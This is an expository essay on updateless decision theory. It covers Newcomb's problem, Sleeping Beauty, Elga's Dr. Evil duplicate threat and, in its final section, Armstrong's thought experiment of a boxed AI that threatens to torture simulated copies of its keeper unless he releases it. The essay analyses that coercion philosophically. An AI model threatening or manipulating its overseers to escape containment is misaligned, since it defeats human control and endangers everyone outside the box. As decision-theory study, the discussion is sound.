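# Simulated boxing and the non-anthropic problem as tests of updateless decision theory

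## Choosing an act after updating and choosing a policy beforehand

On most theories of rational choice, an agent updates its probabilities on what it learns and then picks the best available act. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the update and instead follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the later work on the theory.

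In most ordinary decisions, choosing an act after updating and choosing a policy beforehand lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when somebody predicts, copies or simulates the agent. Simulated boxing is a name for one such case, Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", in which a boxed AI threatens to torment simulated copies of its keeper, who has to consider that he may be one of them. The two procedures also seem to differ in at least one case without prediction, copying or simulation, which is called the non-anthropic problem because it involves no copies ("anthropic" reasoning starts from the fact that one exists as an observer). In this problem, ten people settle on a plan, some of them learn an ordinary fact, and by the usual rules of probability that fact seems to make the plan a mistake.

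Both cases depend on a difference between what an agent would plan and what it would later choose. The same difference appears in an older, simpler puzzle, and the two standard theories of choice give different answers to it.

### Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that outcomes the agent prefers get higher numbers. The expected utility of an act is a weighted sum: take each possible outcome, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results. As crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, explains, this leaves something open, because there is more than one way to fix the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent performs the act. In symbols, for an act A and outcomes O,

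EU(A) = Σ Pr_A(O) × V(A and O),

where V is the utility of the act and outcome together, and everything depends on how one reads Pr_A.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the probability of an outcome O given an act A as a conditional probability. This probability, written P(O | A), is P(O and A) divided by P(A), or how likely O is among the cases in which A is true. Bayes' theorem lets us compute it from the reverse conditional: P(O | A) = P(A | O) × P(O) / P(A). An agent updates when it learns some fact E and replaces all its prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on E. An EDT agent treats its own act as one more piece of evidence and chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed.

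In causal decision theory (CDT), Pr_A(O) is the probability that O would occur if the agent did A. CDT therefore evaluates an act only by its effects, not by what the act merely indicates about the world.

The two readings give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Omega, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, presents two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Omega put $1 million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

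If each dollar is worth one unit of utility and Omega never errs, the EDT agent values one-boxing at 1,000,000 and two-boxing at 1,000, because one-boxing is conclusive evidence that the box is full and two-boxing that it is empty. It therefore one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05 percent accurate. The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If it gives probability p to the box being full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it two-boxes whatever p is.

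Nozick reported that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side was just being silly. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers answer that Omega has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a one-boxer with a full box in front of her has still passed up $1,000. The dispute remains open, but both sides can accept that a CDT agent's answer depends on when it is asked, which is awkward for CDT. Before Omega makes its prediction, the agent would choose to bind itself to one-box, because doing so would cause Omega to fill the box. After the prediction, it takes both boxes.

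LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this kind of conflict, dynamic inconsistency, as the fundamental problem that UDT addresses. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it would later make. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* formulates the contrary ideal as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent sure of following it through could rationally settle on it in advance, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when it comes. For a CDT agent that starts out before Omega's prediction, one-boxing is choosable but not implementable.

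Another way to rescue the CDT agent is to keep its decision theory and change its beliefs. Omega may predict so well by running a simulation of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the agent should then perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. A simulated agent's choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the agent gives probability s to being the simulation and, even if it is the simulation, cares about the money its original will receive. One-boxing gains $1 million if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so CDT recommends one-boxing whenever s is greater than 1/1001.

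### Beliefs about who and when one is

The agent may know every fact about the world, including that the world contains one original and one simulation, and still not know which of the two it is. Philosophers use "indexical information" for information about who, where or when an agent is, and "self-locating belief" for an agent's degree of belief about which of several similar observers it is. They have no agreed rule for assigning such beliefs, and the standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Arnold Zuboff originated the problem in unpublished work in the 1980s, and Adam Elga brought it into wide discussion in 2000.

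Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake and interview her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake and interview her on both Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. Beauty knows all of this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

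Elga answered 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should find Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would feel exactly alike to her. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should find heads and tails equally likely, because the coin is fair and she wakes on Monday either way. The three possibilities (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday) are therefore equally likely, so each has probability 1/3. A betting argument also supports 1/3. If Beauty stakes x at each waking on a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, she bets once and gains 1 − x with heads, and bets twice and loses 2x with tails. Her average result is ½(1 − x) − ½(2x), or ½ − 1½x, so she breaks even at x = 1/3.

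David Lewis answered 1/2, on the grounds that Beauty's probability for heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she learns nothing new about the coin or the world on waking. She already knew that she would wake at least once and be unable to tell the day. One objection is that if someone then tells her it is Monday, she must raise her probability for heads to 2/3, although the toss was fair and a Monday waking was certain. Christopher Hitchcock also argued that a Beauty who answers 1/2 will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Some of Lewis's defenders reply that she avoids this if she chooses by EDT, but Vincent Conitzer has argued that even then she does not. Part of the dispute over what Beauty should believe is therefore now about how she decides.

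The two answers come from two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons within each possible world as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist there in some chosen reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if drawn at random from all possible observers, so a world gets more weight the more observers it contains in one's own situation. Suppose a fair coin toss leads to one observer on heads and two on tails. SSA splits each world's probability among its observers, so the heads observer gets 1/2 and each tails observer gets 1/4. SIA gives each of the three possible observers 1/3. For Beauty's wakings, the probability of heads is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

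Another difficulty with SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class. If Beauty's reference class includes a trillion other observers who exist however the coin lands, then she is about twice as likely to be in the experiment on tails as on heads, and SSA, like SIA, gives her a credence of roughly 1/3 in heads. SIA's answer does not depend on the reference class, provided the class includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from hers.

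The betting calculation that gave 1/3 used only the fair coin, the number of bets and the payoffs, all of which Beauty knew on Sunday. It did not use her belief on waking. If the researchers change the terms so that only one of her two bets counts on tails, the average becomes ½(1 − x) − ½x and she breaks even at 1/2. A Beauty who chooses her betting policy on Sunday gets both cases right without having to settle the philosophical question of what she should believe on waking. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong defends a related procedure for Sleeping Beauty and similar problems on practical grounds. He claims that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

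### The agent as a program

Dai's theory extends this way of choosing to decisions in general. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives a string X containing all the agent's memories and sense data, and must return a string Y, its decision. The question is then what the consequences would be if S returned Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

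The most direct consequence of S returning Y on input X is that any program that calls S with X gets Y back and continues accordingly. Dai also describes logical consequences. If a program contains no copy of S but has a differently written routine, S′, that always gives the same output as S on the same input, then S′ must also return Y on X. Decisions that must match in this way are linked decisions, and they require no causal contact between the agents.

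Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S, possibly in several places. Since the agent does not know which program it inhabits, it works with a list of them, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and with a utility function over how they all run. If its preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, this reduces to a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how the worlds would run if S returned Y on X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai leaves the estimates to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he does not specify. How to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one cannot work out was an open problem in 2009, and Dai described it as one.

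If Omega predicts by simulating the agent in Newcomb's problem, the world program calls S twice with the same input, once when Omega makes its prediction and once when the agent chooses. If S returns "one box", it does so in both calls and the agent gets $1 million. If S returns "both boxes", the agent gets $1,000. The agent does not need a belief about which call it is, because it is choosing the output of both.

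S never conditions on X in this procedure. It uses X only to identify where its output takes effect in the various worlds. Worlds that never call S with X, and that contain nothing linked to its output, run the same way whatever S returns. They add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the comparison, and the agent doesn't have to set their probability to zero.

An agent that chooses its policy beforehand can still learn from experience, as Dai's second worked example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent watches them come out one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red and receives a logarithmic score. The predictions that score best across all possible orders of drawing are the ones a Bayesian would give. Each equals the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at the start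 and 4/9 after one red ball. This is because a prediction made after seeing a red ball first affects the score only in orders that begin with a red ball. Choosing a policy beforehand therefore gives the same answers as updating whenever an agent's response to an observation doesn't affect worlds in which it observes something else. The standard case where that condition fails is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor's payment on one side of a coin toss depends on what the agent would hand over on the other.

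The usual modern statement of UDT is in terms of policies. Write w for a possible world, P(w) for its prior probability, and U(w, π) for the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows policy π. The agent adopts the policy that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

This sum is the ex ante value of the policy. An agent that updates on an observation x and then picks an act a maximises Σ P(w | x) × U(w, a) instead. Here the probabilities are conditional on x, and the agent chooses a single act rather than a policy.

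EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about a case in *UDT1.01*, an essay on UDT's history and computational difficulties. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by paying Omega $100, but not both. The letter arrives with an explanation of this rule. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, and $100 is a small loss next to $10,000. But an owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter in the 99 percent of cases without termites, and so loses an average of $99 to Omega on top of an average of $100 to termites. An owner whose policy is to refuse loses only the $100 to termites. The letter doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so refusing is the better policy, and an owner who follows UDT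 refuses, as does one who follows CDT.

A policy can also be valuable for what it leads other people to do, as the LessWrong entry illustrates with a threat. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals something small anyway, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so under CDT she should let it go. Under UDT she should follow through, but only if people like Bob seldom steal from people who carry out such threats, because then she rarely has to do so. This is hard to accept because the Alice who does have to carry out the threat knows that she is making herself worse off, and her consolation is that she had a good policy.

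### One output or the whole mapping

In Dai's 2009 version, which differs slightly from the policy formula, the agent receives an input and looks for the best output for that input. He later explained, in a passage reproduced in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, that he had often described the theory as optimising S as a whole and had assumed that optimising each output would somehow achieve this. (A comment beneath the 2009 post already had the agent return whatever its creator would have entered for X in a giant lookup table of optimal outputs, which is effectively a policy.) In February 2010, Dai published an apparent counterexample to his assumption.

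*Functional Side Effects*, a later post, quotes the problem. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied the agent and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. This agent's number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on the input "1". The answer depends on what S returns on the input "2", and copy 2 is stuck at the same point in the same reasoning. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to reason the same way and therefore make the same choice, both options have an expected value of $0. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, both have an expected value of $5. The options tie in either case. If the copies break the tie with a rule such as taking the first option in alphabetical order, they both choose A and get nothing.

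Now let the agent choose among whole mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four of them:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the alphabetical rule does no harm here because both copies run the same calculation and choose the same row, the second. Copy 1 then outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. The first method has a problem even without ties. If the second row had higher utility than the third, there would be a single best mapping, but an agent reasoning output by output would still have no premise from which to infer what its twin does.

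*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes both versions, which Dai calls UDT1 (the original) and UDT1.1 (the correction). In UDT1, the mathematical intuition M takes an input X, an output Y and a combined history E of all the world programs, and returns the probability of E if the algorithm answers X with Y. The agent chooses the output Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E). In UDT1.1, M takes a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs and a history E. The agent chooses the mapping f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), without using the input, and only then looks up f(X).

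A UDT1 agent wins the $10 if its M assigns probability 1 to the twin picking the other option. Such an M exists, but supplying it does not repair UDT1, because the agent's builder, not its decision procedure, has then solved the problem.

The LessWrong entry describes a variant in which the loss is less obvious. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The best policy is to take $20 whatever the coin shows. But an agent that chooses one output at a time must guess the simulated agent's answer, and if it thinks "$10" is more than two-thirds likely, $10 is its better choice too. *UDT1.01* compares this to a game whose players are the agent's selves in different situations, all with the same utility function. Even these players can get stuck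 in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player gains by departing alone, when another combination would be better for everyone. This difficulty disappears when all the copies receive the same input, because only the mapping's output for that input then matters.

An agent that chooses a policy beforehand must compare a number of policies that grows double-exponentially with the length of its history. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of five steps, there are 31 points at which the agent might have to act, and so 2³¹, or about two billion, policies. Before it has observed anything, the agent also needs a prior that describes how every relevant predictor would respond to every policy. Both difficulties are easy to miss in thought experiments, which involve few policies and specify the prior.

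### What the theory was for, and when

Dai opened his post by observing that existing decision theories had flaws that showed up as paradoxes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote on the forum, had a rival proposal called timeless decision theory but seemed unlikely to publish it soon, so Dai combined ideas already under discussion there with some of his own. He worked through counterfactual mugging, the urn, and the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that hypothesis is true, an agent's preferences would have to cover all of mathematics. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* dates from June 2012, nearly three years later, so the 2009 post is the safer guide to his thinking at the time.

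The post does not use simulated boxing or the non-anthropic problem as an example, because both came later. It was up by 19 August 2009, when another LessWrong post linked to it. By 10 September, readers were arguing over *Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma*. The non-anthropic problem derives from that post's puzzle about copies in coloured rooms. Armstrong's boxed AI followed in early 2010, and Dai published his correction on 19 February of that year. Dai could not have shaped the original theory to fit either case, so both can serve as tests of it.

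## Dr. Evil and the duplicate who will be tortured

Philosophers were discussing a threat much like the boxed AI's several years before Dai proposed UDT. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never issues false or misleading messages, sends him a message. It tells him that it has just created a duplicate of him, whom it calls Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

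The PDF can't harm Evil himself. If he is sure that he is Evil and doesn't care about duplicates, he has no reason to surrender. Elga argues that once he has read the message, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Evil, so he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

### Why Evil should be unsure who he is

Evil might object that he remembers being Evil. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but that doesn't show that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Evil likewise knows that Dup remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Evil can therefore trust his own memories as a record of Dr. Evil's past, but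 not as evidence that he is Dr. Evil.

Elga states his indifference principle in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a designated individual and time. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the designated individuals are in states that feel exactly the same to them. The principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. O'Leary should therefore give credence 1/2 to its being 1:00, and Evil should give 1/2 to being Dup.

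The principle applies only within a single possible world. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that it does not by itself give 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem, because heads and tails are different worlds. SIA and SSA give different answers for Beauty, but both give Evil a probability of 1/2 of being the duplicate (for SSA, if the reference class includes both men).

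Because of this restriction, the principle doesn't lead to general scepticism. Someone who wonders whether he is a brain in a vat and nothing else exists is considering a different possible world, in which most of his beliefs are false. Elga thinks it reasonable to give such a hypothesis very little credence even if no evidence rules it out. A self-locating sceptical hypothesis, however, fits everything the person believes about the world and conflicts only with his belief about where he is in it. Elga takes an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences all come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that very many of the brains are in states just like his own, he should be confident that he is one of them.

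### The argument from a coin toss

Elga also tries to derive equal credence from other claims. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga adds a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. They make the duplicate however it lands, so the toss shouldn't affect Al's opinion about who he is. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

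1. His credence in heads should be 10 percent.
2. If he supposes that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 percent.
3. If he supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10 percent.

Let p be Al's credence that he is Al. The first two claims make the coin independent of who he is, so "heads and Al" has probability 0.1p and "tails and duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − p). The third claim then requires

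0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is p = 1/2.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which only one of the two men wakes. Al wakes if the coin landed heads, the duplicate wakes if it landed tails, and the other man stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that he has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake in exactly this state however it landed. He can't use his memories of being Al to conclude that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would reach the same conclusion and be wrong.

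Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this defence is circular. The man who wakes has learned that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, so his confidence about who he is has to affect his confidence about the coin. If he begins 90 percent confident that he is Al, Bayes' theorem raises his credence in heads from 10 to 50 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if he begins 50 percent confident that he is Al, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied by email that the third claim could be a premise without a defence if it was appealing on its own.

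The argument has some appeal, because it would be odd for Al to know in advance that whoever wakes will give even odds to a coin that had a 10 percent chance of heads. But someone who already rejects equal credence can accept this oddity, so the argument is not a proof. Azhar and colleagues themselves regard equal credence as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) instead derive equal credence from the principle that one's credence in being a particular one of several identical observers shouldn't depend on what is going on elsewhere. They concede that their proof is so quick that readers may doubt the principle.

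### The credence at which surrender becomes better

Suppose that Evil cares only about what happens to himself, whoever he is. Let q be his credence that he is Dup, T the cost of torture and C the cost of abandoning the plan. If he surrenders, he loses C if he is Evil and nothing if he is Dup, who has no real bomb to give up. If he refuses, he loses T if he is Dup and nothing if he is Evil. The expected cost of surrendering is therefore (1 − q)C and the expected cost of refusing is qT, so surrender is better when

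q > C / (C + T).

With C = 10 and T = 100, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At a credence of 1/2, surrendering has an expected loss of 5 and refusing has an expected loss of 50. If torture is much worse for Evil than losing the plan, surrender is the better act even when his credence is well below 1/2. If he cared enough about the plan that C was 300, the threshold would be 3/4, and at 1/2 he should refuse.

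Elga finds it disturbing that, on his verdict, the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due for torture if it surrendered. The PDF could have answered with thousands of duplicates, and Evil with millions of brains. Suppose that the PDF will torture M duplicates if they refuse to surrender, and Evil has arranged torture for N brains if they surrender. If Evil gives equal credence to every predicament, surrender is better only if MT > C + NT. With the values of C and T above, the PDF needs only one more duplicate than Evil has brains.

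### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that a duplicated man can be unsure who he is but denies that he should assign probability 1/2 to each possibility. He borrows the distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, since she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Keynes's example of uncertainty is the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he thought nobody had a comparable basis for assigning probabilities. Weatherson classes Dr. Evil's ignorance of who he is as uncertainty, and he objects that indifference principles turn ignorance into a precise guide to action.

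He represents an uncertain belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Evil's credence in being Dup might then span 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. This still treats the two possibilities alike, because his credence in being Evil spans the same range.

Weatherson can now resist the coma argument. When Al went to sleep, the coin was a matter of risk. On waking, he learns that it landed heads if and only if he is Al, and because he is uncertain who he is, he becomes uncertain about the coin. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows that Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on, but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and Weatherson thinks that her belief about the die becomes uncertain too. On this view, Al's having no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads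 doesn't give him a reason to keep it the same.

Weatherson also argues that indifference causes trouble when the number of duplicates has no upper limit. In one of his stories, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands 6. Otherwise he releases him for the time being, makes two duplicates of him as he was at the start, and rolls again for both. If he doesn't roll a 6, he makes two duplicates of each of these, and so on. Each Odysseus faces a roll with a 1/6 chance of torture. But if the process stops after one round, Dr. Evil has tortured one Odysseus out of one; after two rounds, two out of three; after three, four out of seven. Whatever the total, an Odysseus who thinks he is equally likely to be any of them gets a probability of torture above 1/2. A defender of indifference must therefore deny that a probability above 1/2 in every possible case implies a probability above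 1/2 overall. Weatherson finds that inference more plausible than the indifference principle, though he doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument.

In Elga's defence, infinite cases cause similar problems even without duplicates, because no standard probability distribution gives equal weight to every whole number. One could keep equal credence in being Evil and being Dup when there is only one duplicate, and leave the infinite cases open.

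Weatherson's treatment of the coma case also has a drawback. If Al's credence in being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, then on waking his credence in heads goes from exactly 10 percent to a range of about 3 to 31 percent. If it ranges from 0 to 1, he no longer has any opinion about how the coin landed, even though he knows that tails was nine times as likely as heads. He can foresee this before he goes to sleep, since it will happen however the coin lands, and it is hard to see why he should abandon a known chance for this reason. Weatherson adds that Al may have stray thoughts on waking that bear on his identity in ways he can't assess. But the duplicate would have had the same thoughts, so they can't help Al tell which one he is.

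A more direct way to reject indifference is to adopt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what he knows. The real Evil may then have evidence that Dup lacks, no matter how similar their experiences feel. Weatherson mentions this view but accepts that using it against Elga without argument would beg the question.

Whether Evil's credence should be 1/2 or a range may not affect his choice. With losses of 10 and 100, every credence from 0.2 to 0.8 is above the threshold of 1/11, so surrendering has the lower expected loss throughout that range. He needs a further rule only if the range extends below 1/11. If that rule is to minimise the worst expected loss, he surrenders even with a range from 0 to 1, since the worst is 10 for surrendering and 100 for refusing.

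### Surrender as a shared policy

An updateless Evil would decide before any message arrives how to respond to one like this. He and Dup reason in the same way from the same experiences, so their decisions are linked and the policy settles what both of them do. If the policy is to surrender, Evil loses his plan and Dup escapes torture. If it is to refuse, Evil keeps his plan and the PDF tortures Dup. (This takes the threat as given, although some threateners only threaten those they expect to yield.)

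This comparison depends on how much weight Evil gives, when he makes the plan, to the torture of a duplicate, not on his credence about who he is. Let c be that weight, where 1 means he minds the duplicate's torture as much as his own and 0 means he doesn't mind it at all. He loses C by surrendering and cT by refusing, so surrender is the better policy when c > C/T, which is 1/10 with the numbers above.

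This threshold matches the earlier one. The condition for surrender after the message was qT > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q/(1 − q) > C/T, so the odds Evil gives to being Dup take the place of c. A credence of 1/2 affects the choice the same way as caring equally about both men, and a credence of 1/11 corresponds to a weight of 1/10.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that, in practical decisions, one's credences about being each of several identical observers are nothing more than such weights. In one example, five copies of a person spend a year in comas and receive food in proportion to 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. On waking, each bets on which number was hers. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they value each copy's winnings in proportion to her body mass, they should all bet on 10. They behave as if they had different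 credences in the two cases, although only their values have changed. Adlam concludes that practical rationality cannot require equal credence, because nobody is rationally obliged to care about copies in a particular way.

Elga's Evil, however, needn't care about anyone but himself. He knows that the PDF will torture Dup if Dup refuses, and this alone leaves him unmoved. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) uses the case to show how the belief "I am Dup" can motivate him to surrender. The same selfish man gives different answers before and after the message:

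| What Evil cares about | Policy chosen before the message | Act chosen after it, with credence 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only himself | Refuse | Surrender |
| Himself and Dup equally | Surrender | Surrender |

In the top row, Evil is dynamically inconsistent. Before reading the message, he is sure who he is and wants to bind himself to refuse, because only a duplicate would suffer for it. After reading it, he wants to be free to surrender. In the bottom row, his choice doesn't depend on his credence if he chooses a policy, but it does if he follows CDT. A CDT agent who cared about Dup but remained certain that he was Evil would refuse, because his surrender wouldn't cause Dup to surrender.

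UDT recommends whatever is in the policy column, so its advice depends on how one translates Evil's selfishness into preferences about the world. A utility function over whole worlds, like that of Dai's agent, can't refer to "me" without specifying who that is. If "me" is the man on the moon, c is 0 and both men refuse. Dup is then tortured for the sake of a plan that was never his, which is hard to accept from his side. If "me" is anyone with Evil's memories and character, c is 1 and both surrender.

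The brain race also changes when Evil chooses a policy. Surrender is now better if cMT > C + cNT. If Evil doesn't care about his duplicates (c = 0), he can ignore any number of them. If he does care, their number still matters, because each additional duplicate is another person who may be tortured.

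## The boxed AI that says its keeper may be a simulation

Armstrong's thought experiment of early 2010 involves the same kind of threat as the Dr. Evil case, but its target has better aims, and giving in may harm everybody else, whereas Dr. Evil's surrender benefits them. An artificial intelligence runs on a computer that lets it do nothing except exchange text with its keeper, Dave, who can let it out but has so far not been persuaded to. As he is about to leave, it threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years if he doesn't release it. It adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replicate his experiences since then, and that it will torture only the copies that decide not to let it out. Finally, it asks how certain he is that he is really outside the box.

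The threat as first stated works only if Dave cares about his copies, and he could answer that he doesn't. With the added details, each copy lives through the same conversation and makes the same choice, and its own answer determines whether the AI tortures it, so Dave has to consider that he may be one of the copies. Armstrong also asks what Dave should do if he knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, and so can't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

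### When the AI makes the copies

Dave can't rule out being a copy by arguing that the AI has only promised to create copies if he refuses, and that none exist yet because he hasn't answered. A copy would reason the same way, because it would also have heard the AI speak in the future tense and would believe that nobody had answered yet, although the original had already refused. O'Leary might make a similar mistake about the time in the trunk of his car. The argument's conclusion is true only for the original, and Dave can't tell whether he is the original.

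The reply is stronger if Dave would switch the AI off as soon as he refused. In Armstrong's wording, the AI creates the copies only after the original Dave refuses. If Dave is sure that the original would cut the power at once, he can conclude that there will never be any copies, because the AI has no use for them if he releases it and no time to run them if he doesn't. He must then be the original, and can safely refuse.

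*The Hour I First Believed* (2018) credits the idea to Armstrong, calls it "simulation capture", and describes a version without this weakness. When the keeper says that he doesn't care about copies, the AI answers that it made them five minutes ago. A million simulated keepers and one real one are hearing the same message. Because the copies already exist, their number doesn't depend on what the original does. If the AI had also finished running the copies, including their torture, before it spoke to the original, he couldn't prevent any of it by switching the AI off. If the keeper gives equal credence to each of the 1,000,001 positions, as Elga's indifference principle requires, his credence in being a copy is 1,000,000/1,000,001.

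*The Hour I First Believed* also considers the possibility that identical copies share one stream of consciousness, so that Dave is in all of them until the AI makes their experiences differ. A keeper who follows UDT doesn't have to decide whether this is true, since he chooses for all the copies at once, as *another attempt to explain udt* describes.

Another reply is that both the original and the copies can refuse, because nobody can both release the AI and be tortured by it. But the AI has made each copy's fate depend on its answer, so a copy that says yes avoids torture even though its answer releases nothing. The reply does expose a weakness in the threat. Once the original has refused, the AI gains nothing by torturing copies, so it has no motive to carry out the threat unless it has somehow bound itself or, as in Armstrong's variant, its design makes it keep its word.

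### What refusing costs, and to whom

In the version where the copies already exist, suppose there are N = 1,000,000 of them, torturing one does 1 unit of harm, and releasing the AI does 10,000,000 units of harm to the world. The copies' decisions are linked to the original's, so the keeper's policy determines what all 1,000,001 of them do. If they refuse, the AI stays in the box and tortures every copy, which does 1,000,000 units of harm. If they agree to release it, the copies escape torture but the original lets the AI out, which does 10,000,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy, as it would be with any number of copies below ten million.

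A keeper who cares equally about all these losses, whoever bears them, reaches the same answer after updating. Suppose he has credence N/(N+1) in being a copy and follows CDT. If he refuses, he causes one case of torture if he is a copy and no harm if he is the original, so the expected loss is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 1. If he says yes, he causes no harm if he is a copy and a loss of 10,000,000 if he is the original, so the expected loss is about 10. These are the two policies' total losses divided by 1,000,001, so the comparison comes out the same way. If he follows EDT, he treats his answer as evidence of what the others answer and compares the full 1,000,000 with 10,000,000. He refuses in either case, although he is almost certain he is a simulation.

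Now suppose the keeper cares only about what happens to himself, whether he is the original or a copy. If he releases the AI, he loses 100 if he is the original, who has to live in the world with it, and nothing if he is a copy. Being tortured is still a loss of 1. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of about 1, and releasing has an expected loss of 100/1,000,001, or about 0.0001. Releasing the AI now looks much better to him, and it would still be better with any number of copies above 100.

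This result depends on the AI making the copies in advance, so that the keeper expects to lose almost nothing by releasing it. In Armstrong's original wording, the AI makes them only if the original keeper refuses. If the copies are exact, a keeper who releases the AI can infer that the original keeper also released it, that there are no copies, and that he is the original. A selfish keeper who follows EDT then expects to lose 100 by releasing the AI and about 1 by refusing, so he refuses.

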